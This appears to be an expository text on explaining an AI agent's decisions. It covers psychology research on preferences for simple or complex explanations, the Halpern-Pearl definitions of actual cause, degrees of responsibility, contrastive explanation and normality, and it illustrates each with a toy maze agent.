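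One group judged whether they would be more likely to meet an elf with only the Yewlie infection or one with both other diseases. They favoured the single disease by 2.19 on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction. The other group judged which of these elves would be more likely to develop both symptoms, and favoured the one with two diseases by 1.41. People therefore seem to take fewer causes as a sign that an explanation is probable to begin with, and more causes as a sign that it fits the evidence.

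If so, the preference for simplicity should weaken when causes may not produce their effects, because fit then matters. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 66 people and the alien diseases. When every disease always caused its symptoms, the preference for the single disease was 3.81. They then made the diseases less reliable but kept the true fit of the two explanations about equal. For example, the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time, while each of the other two caused its own symptom 90% of the time, so together they caused both symptoms about 80% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.8$). The preference fell to 3.00, and to about 2.5 with still less reliable diseases, but it stayed well above zero.

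People's preference for a single cause also depends on the subject of the explanation. Johnson and colleagues used twelve scenarios about physical systems (such as ultraviolet waves), living things, artifacts (robots, clocks and toys) and social life (such as a volleyball team). In one study, 174 people judged either how probable each explanation was beforehand or how well it fitted. In another, 390 people chose between the explanations. Positive numbers in the table indicate a preference for the single cause.

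| Judgment | Physical | Living | Artifacts | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable beforehand | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| Better fit to the evidence | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Overall choice, causes always work | 2.76 | 2.59 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Overall choice, causes sometimes fail | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.81 | 1.22 |

People expect social events to have many causes and physical events to have few, and they judged accordingly. Still, their overall choice was the single cause in every column, even for social events, where their separate judgments favored the pair. Johnson and colleagues think the exact percentages in the last study may have kept people from relying on complexity as a sign of fit. Nobody in these studies judged a learning program. If people think of one as a machine, the artifact column applies, but an agent that seems to have goals might seem closer to the social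 cases.

The way the causes combine can also reverse the preference. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation in one of three arrangements:

- One cause produces two separate effects, or two causes produce one effect each, as with the clock. The preference for the simple explanation was strongest here.
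- One cause produces a single effect, or two causes produce it only together, as when a forest burns only if two arsonists both drop a match. The preference was modest.
- One cause produces a single effect, or two causes are present and either would have been enough, as when lightning and an arsonist both strike the same dry forest. People preferred the explanation with two causes.

When Liquin and Lombrozo told people how common and how reliable the causes were, with equal figures for both explanations, the preference for simplicity weakened and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed. This fits the idea that people were partly using the number of causes to guess probabilities they hadn't been given. It also explains much of the apparent conflict with Zemla and colleagues, whose joined answers listed causes that could each have contributed separately.

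### Complicated events and efficient means

Two other accounts aren't based on probability. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They described the same kind of event with either one relevant detail or three, and varied how complex its explanation was. Participants found more complex explanations more satisfying in both cases, but satisfaction rose faster with complexity when the event had three details.

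So the experiment only partly supports matching. Added complexity made explanations of the one-detail events better, when it should have made them worse if people simply wanted explanation and event to match. Fit might also explain Lim and Oppenheimer's result, since a longer explanation has more to account for when the event has more details.

In *Doing things efficiently*, Sehl, Friedman and Denison trace the preference for simple explanations to a general liking for efficient means. They ran seven experiments with 2,820 people, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Participants read about a simple and a complex way of producing an outcome. Some judged which was the more appealing explanation of why the outcome had happened, and others judged which was the more appealing way to bring it about. Both groups preferred the simple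 way when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were. When they had these statistics, the preference often shrank and reversed for both kinds of judgment.

Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* quotes the three researchers' conclusion that the goal of an explanation is to describe what caused an outcome, and that citing fewer causes reaches this goal more efficiently, just as using fewer causes produces the outcome more efficiently. The matching results would be expected if both judgments come from the same source. They don't prove it, because anyone who thinks that fewer causes leave less to go wrong would show the same pattern in both judgments.

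These accounts can all be partly right. People may skip absent causes to save effort, treat fewer causes as a sign that an explanation is probable, and like simplicity in general. The evidence doesn't favour any one of these as the only source of the preference for fewer causes, but most of it indicates that the preference weakens when people have usable figures about the causes or when one cause doesn't seem enough to produce the event.

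### Explaining a program's conclusions

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, asked the question about an artificial system. Their system, called Consensus, reasons by formal logic from reports and stored facts, for example to detect whether a ship is fishing illegally. It produces a complete record of its reasoning, which is far too detailed for most users. Blom and colleagues wrote three rules for shortening the record:

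- *Flatten Logic* removes purely logical steps and repeated statements.
- *Flatten Rules* removes the general rules that connect facts to a conclusion, such as the definition of illegal fishing.
- *Filter Knowledge* removes background facts.

One study recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six predictions about weather or ships, each with a shorter and a longer explanation side by side, and rated both explanations for understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust. They generally rated the longer explanations higher.

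The exceptions show that people valued helpful new information. When the longer explanation added only logical steps and repetitions, the ratings did not reliably differ, and 65% said it had no additional helpful information. The same happened with some background facts. About 75% found nothing extra in the longer explanations of a heatwave warning and its companion scenario, and one participant dismissed the added material as common sense. In the heatwave case, the added fact was that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25.

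Other additions helped. One reader of a fog prediction found the version without the connecting rules disjointed, and preferred the one that explained why the conditions produce fog. The same reader found the humidity figures helpful for understanding a warning about thunderstorm asthma. Five people with a defence background reacted similarly. One of them pointed out that the definition of "illegal fishing activities" was needed because an activity can meet it without involving any fish.

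Blom and colleagues conclude that the kind of causal information in an explanation matters more than whether the explanation is simple or complex. A good explanation includes what the listener needs to connect the facts, which they call coherence, and leaves out what the listener already knows. Lim and Oppenheimer had divided simplicity in a similar way, into the number of elements and the consistency of the relations among them. On their view, removing a rule makes an explanation simpler by reducing the number of elements, but can also make it less simple by making the relations among the remaining elements less consistent.

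Several things limit what this means for learned agents. Participants rated how good the explanations seemed, but Blom and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people make better decisions. They also used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (0.1 instead of the usual 0.05). They explain the preference for longer explanations by noting that participants had to judge whether the evidence supported the prediction, and that Johnson and colleagues had found that people prefer complexity when judging fit. But none of the five ratings was directly about fit. Finally, Consensus has a record of its reasoning to shorten, while an agent whose policy is a neural network does not, so an explainer has to find the causes before deciding what to cut.

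### What to ask before cutting a cause

An explainer should drop a true cause from an explanation only if the remaining causes would still lead the particular listener to expect the action. The maze agent turns back only when a guard is near and its shield is off. The shield is off 90% of the time, and guards are near 10% of the time. A listener who knows this and hears that a guard was near should expect a 90% chance that the agent turns back. Mentioning the shield as well raises this to 100%. If the listener hears only that the shield was off, the expected chance is 10%. So the explainer can often drop the shield but not the guard. If the shield were off only half the time, mentioning the guard alone would lead the listener to expect a 50% chance, and the shield would be worth mentioning too.

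These figures depend on the watcher understanding the connection. Someone who has never seen the agent may not know that guards matter to it, and may need the rule ("it avoids guards when it has no shield") more than a second fact. The forecasts of fog and the definition of illegal fishing suggest that this rule should be among the last things cut from an explanation. Statements that repeat another, or that the watcher can already see are true, should be cut early.

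It also helps to ask whether a cause is an absence. "The shield was off" describes something missing, and the clock experiments suggest that people easily overlook such facts even when they read them. The explainer could instead name a state and say that the agent was "exposed". The results for the machines with two power modes give some reason to think this would help, but each mode also had its own effect, and nobody has tested whether a new label alone is enough.

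Finally, the explainer should find out whether the watcher already suspects another cause. If the watcher blames a low battery, "a guard was near" may not rule that out, because the battery could have been low as well. The explainer should then add that the battery was not a cause, which a short explanation would normally leave out.

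## Finding the causes of a decision and narrowing them by contrast

The search for an action's causes usually starts with the *but-for test*, under which $C$ caused $E$ if both happened and $E$ would not have happened but for $C$. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to at least David Hume in 1748 and thinks it may be the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits.

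To test whether a fact caused an agent's action, we can change that one input and run the policy again. In the maze, where $A = G \times N$, the guard being near ($G = 1$) and the shield being off ($N = 1$) both pass this test, because setting either to 0 changes $A$ from 1 to 0.

Now suppose the agent turned back if *either* fact held, so that $A = \max(G, N)$. In the same situation, removing the guard does not change the action because the shield is still off, and turning on the shield does not change it because the guard is still there. Neither fact counts as a cause of the action under this test.

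The test also fails when one cause produces an effect before another cause can, which philosophers call *preemption*. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw seems to be the cause, but without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

A policy made of ordered rules can behave in the same way. Suppose the agent turns back if it finds a guard, and otherwise checks its shield and turns back if the shield is off. When a guard is near and the shield is off, the agent turns back because of the guard and never checks the shield. But without the guard, it would have checked the shield and turned back anyway, so the guard fails the but-for test.

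### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl handle both problems by applying the but-for test while setting some of the other variables by hand. They published a first definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions have the same basic structure. Let $X$ be the variable or variables proposed as the cause, with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the event. The 2005 version requires the following:

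- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- AC2(a): There are other variables $W$, values $w$ for them, and changed values $x'$ for $X$, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened with $X$ set to $x'$ and $W$ set to $w$.
- AC2(b): With $X$ at its actual values, $\varphi$ would still have happened if we had set all or only some of the variables in $W$ to their values in $w$. This must also hold if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
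- AC3: No smaller part of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2(a) is

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

which means that in model $M$ and context $u$, these interventions would have prevented $\varphi$. AC3 is the minimality condition. Halpern's example is that if dropping a lit match caused a fire, then without AC3, dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

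Take the agent that turns back if either fact holds. To test whether the guard is a cause, let $W$ be the shield variable and set $N = 0$, so that the shield is on. The agent then turns back if there is a guard and goes on if there isn't. It also turns back if there is a guard and the shield stays off, so AC2(b) holds. The guard is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the shield being off.

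The 2001 version had a weaker AC2(b), which applied only when *all* the variables in $W$ took their new values. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which this gives the wrong answer. Their case involves a loaded gun that nobody fires, but the maze agent can have the same structure. Give an engineer a button that makes the agent turn back, and let $E = 1$ when the engineer presses it:

$$A = \max(G \times N,\; E)$$

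Suppose a guard is near, the shield is on, and the agent turns back because the engineer presses the button. The guard had nothing to do with the turn, because the agent ignores guards when its shield is on. But the 2001 definition counts the guard as a cause, because it lets us turn the shield off and release the button, and then the agent turns back only if there is a guard. The 2005 definition rules this out by also requiring the agent to turn back if we release the button but leave the shield on, and the agent doesn't turn back in that case.

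*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* simplifies the definition by letting us hold other variables only at their actual values. AC2(b) then follows from the other conditions, so Halpern drops it. In the either-fact version of the maze, we can no longer turn the shield on to test the guard. Only changing both facts makes the agent go on, so the cause is "a guard was near *and* the shield was off", and each fact is only *part of a cause*.

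Holding variables at their actual values also solves the problem of the ordered rules, if the model has a variable for whether each rule fired. The shield rule did not actually fire. If we hold that fixed and remove the guard, the agent goes on, so the guard is a cause. The shield being off is not a cause, because turning it on makes no difference whatever else we hold fixed. The model needs the rule variables because a model with only the guard, the shield and the action would be the same for the ordered rules as for the either-fact version.

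The table shows whether the guard is a cause of turning back in each case.

| Policy and situation | But-for test | 2001 | 2005 | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts needed, both hold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Either fact enough, both hold | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Guard rule first, both hold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Button pressed, guard near, shield on | No | Yes | No | No |

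Halpern proves that a single fact that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three definitions. He also proves that every fact in a cause under the modified definition is itself a cause under the other two, so the modified definition is the strictest.

The modified definition's extra strictness helps when something guards against a danger that never arises. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the person to survive, but it is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The same problem arises when the original maze agent walks down an empty corridor with its shield on. The shield is a cause of the agent's going on under the older definitions, but under the modified one it is only part of a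 cause, together with the absence of a guard.

Even this doesn't fully match people's judgments. The antidote case has the same equation as a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started alone, but lightning seems to be a cause of the fire, while the antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of survival. The equations can't account for this difference, which is one reason Halpern and others add information about what is normal.

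Numerical inputs, such as the distances or speeds an agent reacts to, raise a further difficulty, because the older definitions can make the list of causes depend on which values the explainer allows the other inputs to take. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, because the fish die whatever B does. Under the older definitions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern doesn't claim to know the right answer, but notes that the law would typically want to hold B partly responsible.

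Halpern says that he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is the right one. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that researchers have argued about how to ignore a backup cause, such as Billy's throw, without asking why anyone should want to ignore it. He answers that we are often unsure of the model's details, so we should consider simpler versions of it. Roughly, he counts $C$ as a cause of $E$ if removing certain causal arrows can give a model in which $E$ might have turned out differently without $C$. In the bottle example, he removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle might then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

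These disputes matter less when the model treats a policy as one equation whose inputs don't affect each other. Holding an input at its actual value then makes no difference, so applying the modified definition only requires finding each minimal set of inputs whose values could be changed to make the agent act differently. An input that is enough on its own is a but-for cause. If no single input is enough, the explainer should try pairs.

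### Degrees of responsibility

In both the original maze and the either-fact version, the guard is a cause under the 2005 definition, but it seems more important when the agent would have gone on without it. Hana Chockler and Halpern measure this with the *degree of responsibility*. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to reach a situation in which the event depends on the cause by the but-for test, then

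$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. In the original maze, the guard already passes the but-for test, so $k = 0$ and its responsibility is 1. In the either-fact version, the guard makes a difference only after one change, turning the shield on, so $k = 1$ and its responsibility is 1/2. The shield has the same responsibility as the guard in both versions. In Halpern's example, if a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before any one remaining vote is decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's responsibility is 1.

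*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which this measure broadly matched how people assign responsibility. It also describes the *degree of blame*, which is the responsibility someone should expect to have, given what they know. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, although one of them has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0. An engineer who is unsure about a policy can average in the same way. If they think the original and either-fact versions are equally likely, they should expect the guard's responsibility to be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

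Responsibility can help an explainer drop minor causes when many facts would each have been enough, but not choose between the guard and the shield in the original maze, where both have a responsibility of 1.

### How hard it is to find causes

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them can grow with the size of the problem. In an *NP* problem, one can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence, such as a set $W$ and new values showing that something is a cause. In a *co-NP* problem, the same is true of a "no" answer. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level harder than NP, because even checking the evidence may require a search. A problem in a class is *complete* for that class if it is as hard as any other problem in the class. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

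The table shows the difficulty of deciding whether a given fact, or set of facts, is a cause.

| Definition | Cause with one variable | Cause with any number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete (NP-complete if all variables have two values) | The same, since causes always have one variable |
| 2005 | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even with two-valued variables | $D_2^P$-complete |
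| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | $D_1^P$-complete |

The $D$ classes arise because AC2 requires that suitable changes exist, while AC3 requires that no smaller set would do. A $D_1^P$ problem combines an NP question with a co-NP one, and a $D_2^P$ problem combines the corresponding questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 definition, using the fact that its causes always have one variable. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that causes under the 2005 definition can have more than one variable, contrary to what he and Pearl had thought. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues then proved the results for the 2005 definition, and Halpern proved the results for the modified definition.

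These results describe the worst case, and many real questions are much easier. For example, the but-for test on the maze agent takes two runs of the policy. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. The Atari agents described earlier receive 28,224 numbers for each decision, so testing every pair, with just one altered value per input, would take about 398 million runs. Using a few meaningful variables therefore makes the causes easier to find and to understand.

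### What the listener already knows

To make precise how an explanation depends on the listener, Halpern and Pearl represent what a listener knows by a set $K$ of contexts, which contains every situation that the listener still considers possible. $X = x$ explains $\varphi$ to that listener if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: $\varphi$ is true in every context in $K$, so the listener accepts that it happened.
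- EX2: In every context in $K$ where $X = x$ is true, it is a *sufficient cause* of $\varphi$, which means that it satisfies AC1 and AC2 but may include unnecessary facts.
- EX3: No smaller part of $X = x$ satisfies EX2.
- EX4: $X = x$ is true in some contexts in $K$ and false in others, so the listener doesn't already know whether it is true.

Under these conditions, surprisingly, the agent's action in the original maze can have no explanation for some watchers. A watcher who knows the equation $A = G \times N$ and sees the agent turn back can work out that a guard is near and the shield is off. That leaves only one context in $K$, so nothing can satisfy EX4. Halpern and Pearl accept the same result for a fire that needed two arsonists, if the listener knows that nothing else could have started it and so has nothing left to learn.

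The explanation must include more if the engineer's button could also have made the agent turn back. The watcher sees the agent turn back but can't see the guard, the shield or the button. "A guard was near and the shield was off" is then an explanation, but "a guard was near" is not, because the watcher can't rule out that the shield was on and the engineer pressed the button.

This standard is very strict, so Halpern and Pearl also define *partial explanations*. The *goodness* of a partial explanation is the probability that the stated fact was a cause, given that it is true and the event happened. Their example is Victoria, who has a tan and went to the Canary Islands. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, her holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. (She could also have gone to a tanning salon.)

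A partial explanation can have very high goodness even if the listener learns almost nothing from it. Halpern and Pearl give the example of explaining a fire by the presence of oxygen. They therefore discuss a second measure, *explanatory power*, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defines as the probability of the event given the stated fact, judged before anyone knows that the event happened.

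Suppose the engineer presses the button 2% of the time, regardless of the guard and the shield. As before, guards are near 10% of the time and the shield is off 90% of the time. Before seeing what the agent does, the watcher should expect it to turn back with probability $0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.02$, or about 11%. With the 2005 definition of cause, the two measures are as follows.

| Stated fact | Goodness | Explanatory power |
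|---|---|---|
| A guard was near | 99.8% | 90% |
| The shield was off | 85% | 12% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The shield is like the oxygen. If it was off, it was probably a cause of the turn, but hearing about it raises the expected chance of turning back only from 11% to 12%. The guard scores well on both measures, so it is a good short answer for a watcher who knows how the agent works and how common guards are.

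### Comparing the action with something else

The question so far has been "why did the agent turn back?", but the person asking often has a particular comparison in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why $P$ happened rather than $Q$, one should cite a cause of $P$ that has no counterpart in the history of $Q$ not happening. This *difference condition* uses the comparison to narrow the answer.

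*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) illustrates this with a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. It calls something a bee if it has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. All five features are causes of the answer "bee". If someone asks why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", only the stinger and the number of wings make a difference.

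Miller formalized Lipton's condition using structural causal models. Following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, he distinguishes two types of question. An *alternative* question asks why one outcome happened rather than an imaginary foil in the same situation, as in "why did it turn back rather than go on?" A *congruent* question compares two situations that both occurred, as in "why did it turn back now when it went on ten steps ago?" Miller calls the actual outcome used for comparison a *surrogate* because it stands in for an imaginary foil.

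The answer to either type of question is a pair of values for the same variables, such as "a guard was near now, but not then". For a congruent question, Miller's conditions are these:

- CCC1: The value in the present situation is a cause, or part of a cause, of the present outcome.
- CCC2: The value in the other situation is a cause, or part of a cause, of the other outcome.
- CCC3: The two situations share none of the cited values.
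- CCC4: One can't add further variables to the pair and still meet the other conditions.

An alternative question involves only one situation, so the second value must be a cause, or part of a cause, of the foil under some intervention on the model.

### Working through the maze

In the original maze, suppose the watcher asks, "Why now and not ten steps ago?" Ten steps ago the shield was also off, but no guard was near. The shield has the same value in both situations, so CCC3 excludes it. The agent turned back now because a guard was near and went on earlier because none was, so the answer is the guard alone.

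Now suppose the watcher asks, "Why here and not in the last room?" A guard was near in that room too, but the shield was on. This time CCC3 excludes the guard, and the answer is that the shield is off.

| Compared with | Guard near? | Shield off? | Agent | Remaining cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps ago | No | Yes | Went on | Guard |
| The last room | Yes | No | Went on | Shield |
| A moment with no guard and the shield on | No | No | Went on | Both |

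The last row shows that a comparison doesn't always shorten the answer. How often it does depends on the agent's history. The maze agent goes on 91% of the time, and 81% of the time overall it goes on with the shield off and no guard near. So if the watcher compares the turn with a random moment when the agent went on, there is an 89% chance that only the guard remains, about a 1% chance that only the shield remains, and about a 10% chance that both remain.

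An explainer can check these answers by running the policy. Miller proves that if we take all the differences his definition finds and copy their values from one situation into the other, the outcome changes to match. If we remove the guard from the current situation, the agent goes on as it did ten steps ago, and if we add a guard near the agent in the earlier situation, it turns back as it does now.

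Alternative questions can be less helpful. The answer to "Why did it turn back rather than go on?" still includes both the guard and the shield, because changing either would have made the agent go on. When the agent has only two possible actions, naming the other one adds nothing to the plain question.

The question becomes more useful if the agent has a third action. Suppose that when a guard is near and the shield is off, the agent hides if there is an alcove nearby and turns back if there isn't. In all other cases it goes on. If the agent turns back, the guard, the exposed state of the agent and the lack of an alcove are all causes. "Why did it turn back rather than hide?" leaves only the alcove, since hiding would also have required a guard and no shield. "Why did it turn back rather than go on?" leaves the guard and the shield but not the alcove, which only affects *how* the agent avoids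 a guard. The two answers have nothing in common, though both are true explanations of the same action. (Researchers have since generated contrastive answers for an agent that plays StarCraft.)

Miller's definition also covers comparisons between two versions of a program, which is useful for agents because training changes their policies. Suppose last week's version ignored guards and went on in exactly the same situation. Every input is the same, so the difference must come from a change in the rule.

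Finally, Miller uses both the contrast and what the listener knows to narrow the explanation. In one of his examples, a planning program picks one action rather than another because it has one goal and lacks a second. The listener already knows about the first goal, so the explanation mentions only the lack of the second. Miller notes that many systems that answer contrastive questions instead give two full explanations, one for what happened and one for the foil, and leave the listener to find the difference.

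### Guessing the foil

An explainer who guesses at an unstated foil may answer the wrong question. Miller repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

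If the explainer guesses the wrong comparison, the watcher's reply usually shows it. Suppose the explainer assumes that the watcher is thinking of ten steps ago, and says that a guard was near. If the watcher was thinking of the last room, they will probably reply, "but there was a guard in there too". The guard was present in both situations, so it can't explain the difference. The explainer now knows which comparison the watcher meant, and can answer that the shield was on in that room.

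An explainer can catch some of these mistakes earlier by checking the cited cause against several likely foils. For example, "a guard was near" answers "why not ten steps ago?" but not "why not in the last room?" or "why not hide?". If the explainer can't tell which question the watcher means, asking is safer than guessing. Naming the comparison in the answer, as in "unlike ten steps ago, a guard is near", also lets the watcher check whether the explainer understood the question.

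When asking isn't possible, similarity is a reasonable guide, because Lipton observed that people tend to compare things that are closely related. If a program labels a bird a crow, someone is more likely to ask why it didn't choose "magpie" than why it didn't choose "emu". For the maze agent, this suggests starting with a recent moment or a similar room where it acted differently. None of the work discussed here tested how often such a guess would be right.

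Some foils are impossible. If the watcher asks why the agent didn't jump over the guard, and the agent can't jump, no change to the guard or the shield would have made it jump, so Miller's definition gives no contrastive cause. He thinks the explainer should say that the foil could not have happened, which corrects the watcher's understanding of the agent.

### Do all why-questions need a foil?

Dennis Temple argued that the contrastive question "why $P$ rather than $Q$?" just means "why $P$ and not $Q$?", which is an ordinary question about a compound fact. If he is right, an explainer needs only the ordinary definition of a cause to answer it.

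Lipton replied that the two questions require different answers. Explaining "$P$ and not $Q$" means explaining both parts, which can require all their causes. A contrastive question requires much less. In Miller's bee example, someone who knows only that the insect in the picture has four wings can't explain why the program answered "bee", because that also depended on the legs, eyes and stinger. But they can explain why it answered "bee" rather than "fly". In the maze with alcoves, someone who knows there was no alcove can explain why the agent turned back rather than hid, even without knowing what it was avoiding.

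Lipton's reply shows that contrastive questions differ from plain ones, but not that every question is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber count "plain fact" questions as a separate type. One response is that even a plain question implies a comparison. Germund Hesslow gave the example of a barn that burned down after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen and dry hay were also causes, but most people would accept the cigarette as the explanation, because other barns have oxygen and dry hay and don't burn down. On this view, "why did the barn catch fire?" means "why did this barn catch fire when ordinary barns don't?"

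This response works for events that stand out from what normally happens. It is less convincing for someone who is seeing the maze agent for the first time and doesn't know how it usually behaves. That person may just want to know how the action came about.

Explainers don't have to settle the matter, because the formal definitions handle both kinds of question. Miller proved that one can also find a contrastive explanation by taking non-contrastive partial explanations of the fact and of the foil and keeping only what differs. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) extends this approach to other definitions of explanation, and points out that the approach gives non-contrastive explanations an "elevated status". The explainer therefore needs the ordinary causes in either case. If the watcher has a foil in mind, it narrows the list, sometimes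 to a single cause. Otherwise both the guard and the shield remain, and the explainer needs some other reason to mention only one of them.

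## Choosing which one or two causes to mention

When someone starts a forest fire by dropping a lit match, the match and the oxygen in the air both pass the but-for test, but people say the match caused the fire and rarely mention the oxygen. The maze agent's turn depends on both the guard and the shield in the same way.

Hesslow explained that we don't blame oxygen for the barn fire because oxygen doesn't set that barn apart from ordinary ones. Psychologists have developed the similar idea that people pick out causes that depart from what is normal. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) trace the evidence for this to Hilton and Slugoski (1986), and imagine a place where people strike matches regularly but fires start only on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. People should be more willing to name oxygen as the cause of a fire there.

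"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In 2008, Knobe and Fraser told people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take the pens. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, so both do something usual, but only the professor breaks a rule. Later, the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and −1.2 for the same statement about the assistant.

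Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, report that Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a weaker effect. The professor's average was 4.05 and the assistant's was 2.51, so people were roughly neutral about whether the professor was the cause and disagreed that the assistant was. When the rules allowed professors to take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different.

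Rules can also outweigh frequency when people choose a cause. Icard and colleagues describe a version by Roxborough and Cumby in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not supposed to but always did. An assistant taking a pen was therefore the unusual event, but people still tended to name the professor as the cause.

### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock add normality to the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause. They call a complete assignment of values to the model's variables a *world*, and they rank worlds by normality. Two worlds can be incomparable, usually because one variable has a more typical value in the first world and another has a more typical value in the second.

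A *witness* for a cause is an altered world that passes the definition's test, because the event doesn't happen in it. Halpern and Hitchcock use witnesses in two ways:

- A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.
- Causes with more normal witnesses rank higher, and people tend to name the highest-ranking cause.

For the forest fire, the witness for the match is a world with oxygen but no match, which is normal. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match but no oxygen, which is much stranger than what actually happened, so the oxygen doesn't count as a cause. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking changes, so the oxygen does count.

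The maze example works like the forest example. The actual situation happens 9% of the time. The witness for the guard, a moment with no guard and the shield off, happens 81% of the time, while the witness for the shield, a moment with a guard near and the shield on, happens 1% of the time. If we rank worlds by frequency, only the guard counts as a cause.

Many philosophers would object to that last step. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to single one out. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations of a causal model are objective, but that judgments about actual causes serve other purposes, such as assigning responsibility, and can reasonably depend on norms. Under either view, an explainer can leave the shield out of its answer as long as it keeps the shield in the record of what the action depended on.

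Normality also distinguishes the case of the bodyguard's unneeded antidote from that of the forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, although both cases have the same equation. Poison and antidotes are both unusual in coffee. The actual world contains only the antidote and the witness contains only the poison, so their normality can't be compared and the antidote isn't a cause. In the forest fire case, the witness contains neither lightning nor a match, which makes it more normal than the actual world, so the lightning and the match are both causes.

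The approach has trouble with the version of the maze agent that turns back if *either* a guard is near or its shield is off. When both are true, the only witness for either is a world with no guard and the shield on. That world is more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in the other, so the two are incomparable and the turn has no cause. Halpern and Hitchcock allow exceptions to their guideline when there is a reason to rank such worlds. But the guard and the shield share a witness, so no ranking of worlds can place one above the other as a cause.

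*Following the FAD* presents evidence that Halpern and Hitchcock's theory and two related ones fail to match what ordinary people say about several variations on a simple scenario. It proposes a repair, drawing on the view that people's causal statements are partly about responsibility.

### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

Icard and colleagues give each cause a score. They suppose that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that they more readily imagine things that are common or proper. To score the guard, imagine the situation many times, with a guard near in 10% of the cases:

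1. If there is no guard, keep the shield as it actually was and check whether the agent would have gone on. This tests whether the guard was *necessary*.
2. If there is a guard, let the shield vary as it usually does and check whether the agent turns back. This tests whether a guard is generally *sufficient*.

The score is the share of imagined cases that pass their test. For a cause $C$,

$$\kappa(C) = P(C=0) \times \text{necessity} + P(C=1) \times \text{sufficiency}$$

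In the original maze, each fact was necessary, so its necessity is 1. A guard is sufficient when the shield is off, which is 90% of the time, and the shield being off is sufficient when a guard is near, which is 10% of the time. The scores are

$$\kappa(G) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$$
$$\kappa(N) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

In the version where either fact is enough, neither fact was necessary and each is always sufficient, so each fact's score is its own probability, which is 0.1 for the guard and 0.9 for the shield. The explainer should therefore name the rare fact when the agent needs both and the common fact when either is enough.

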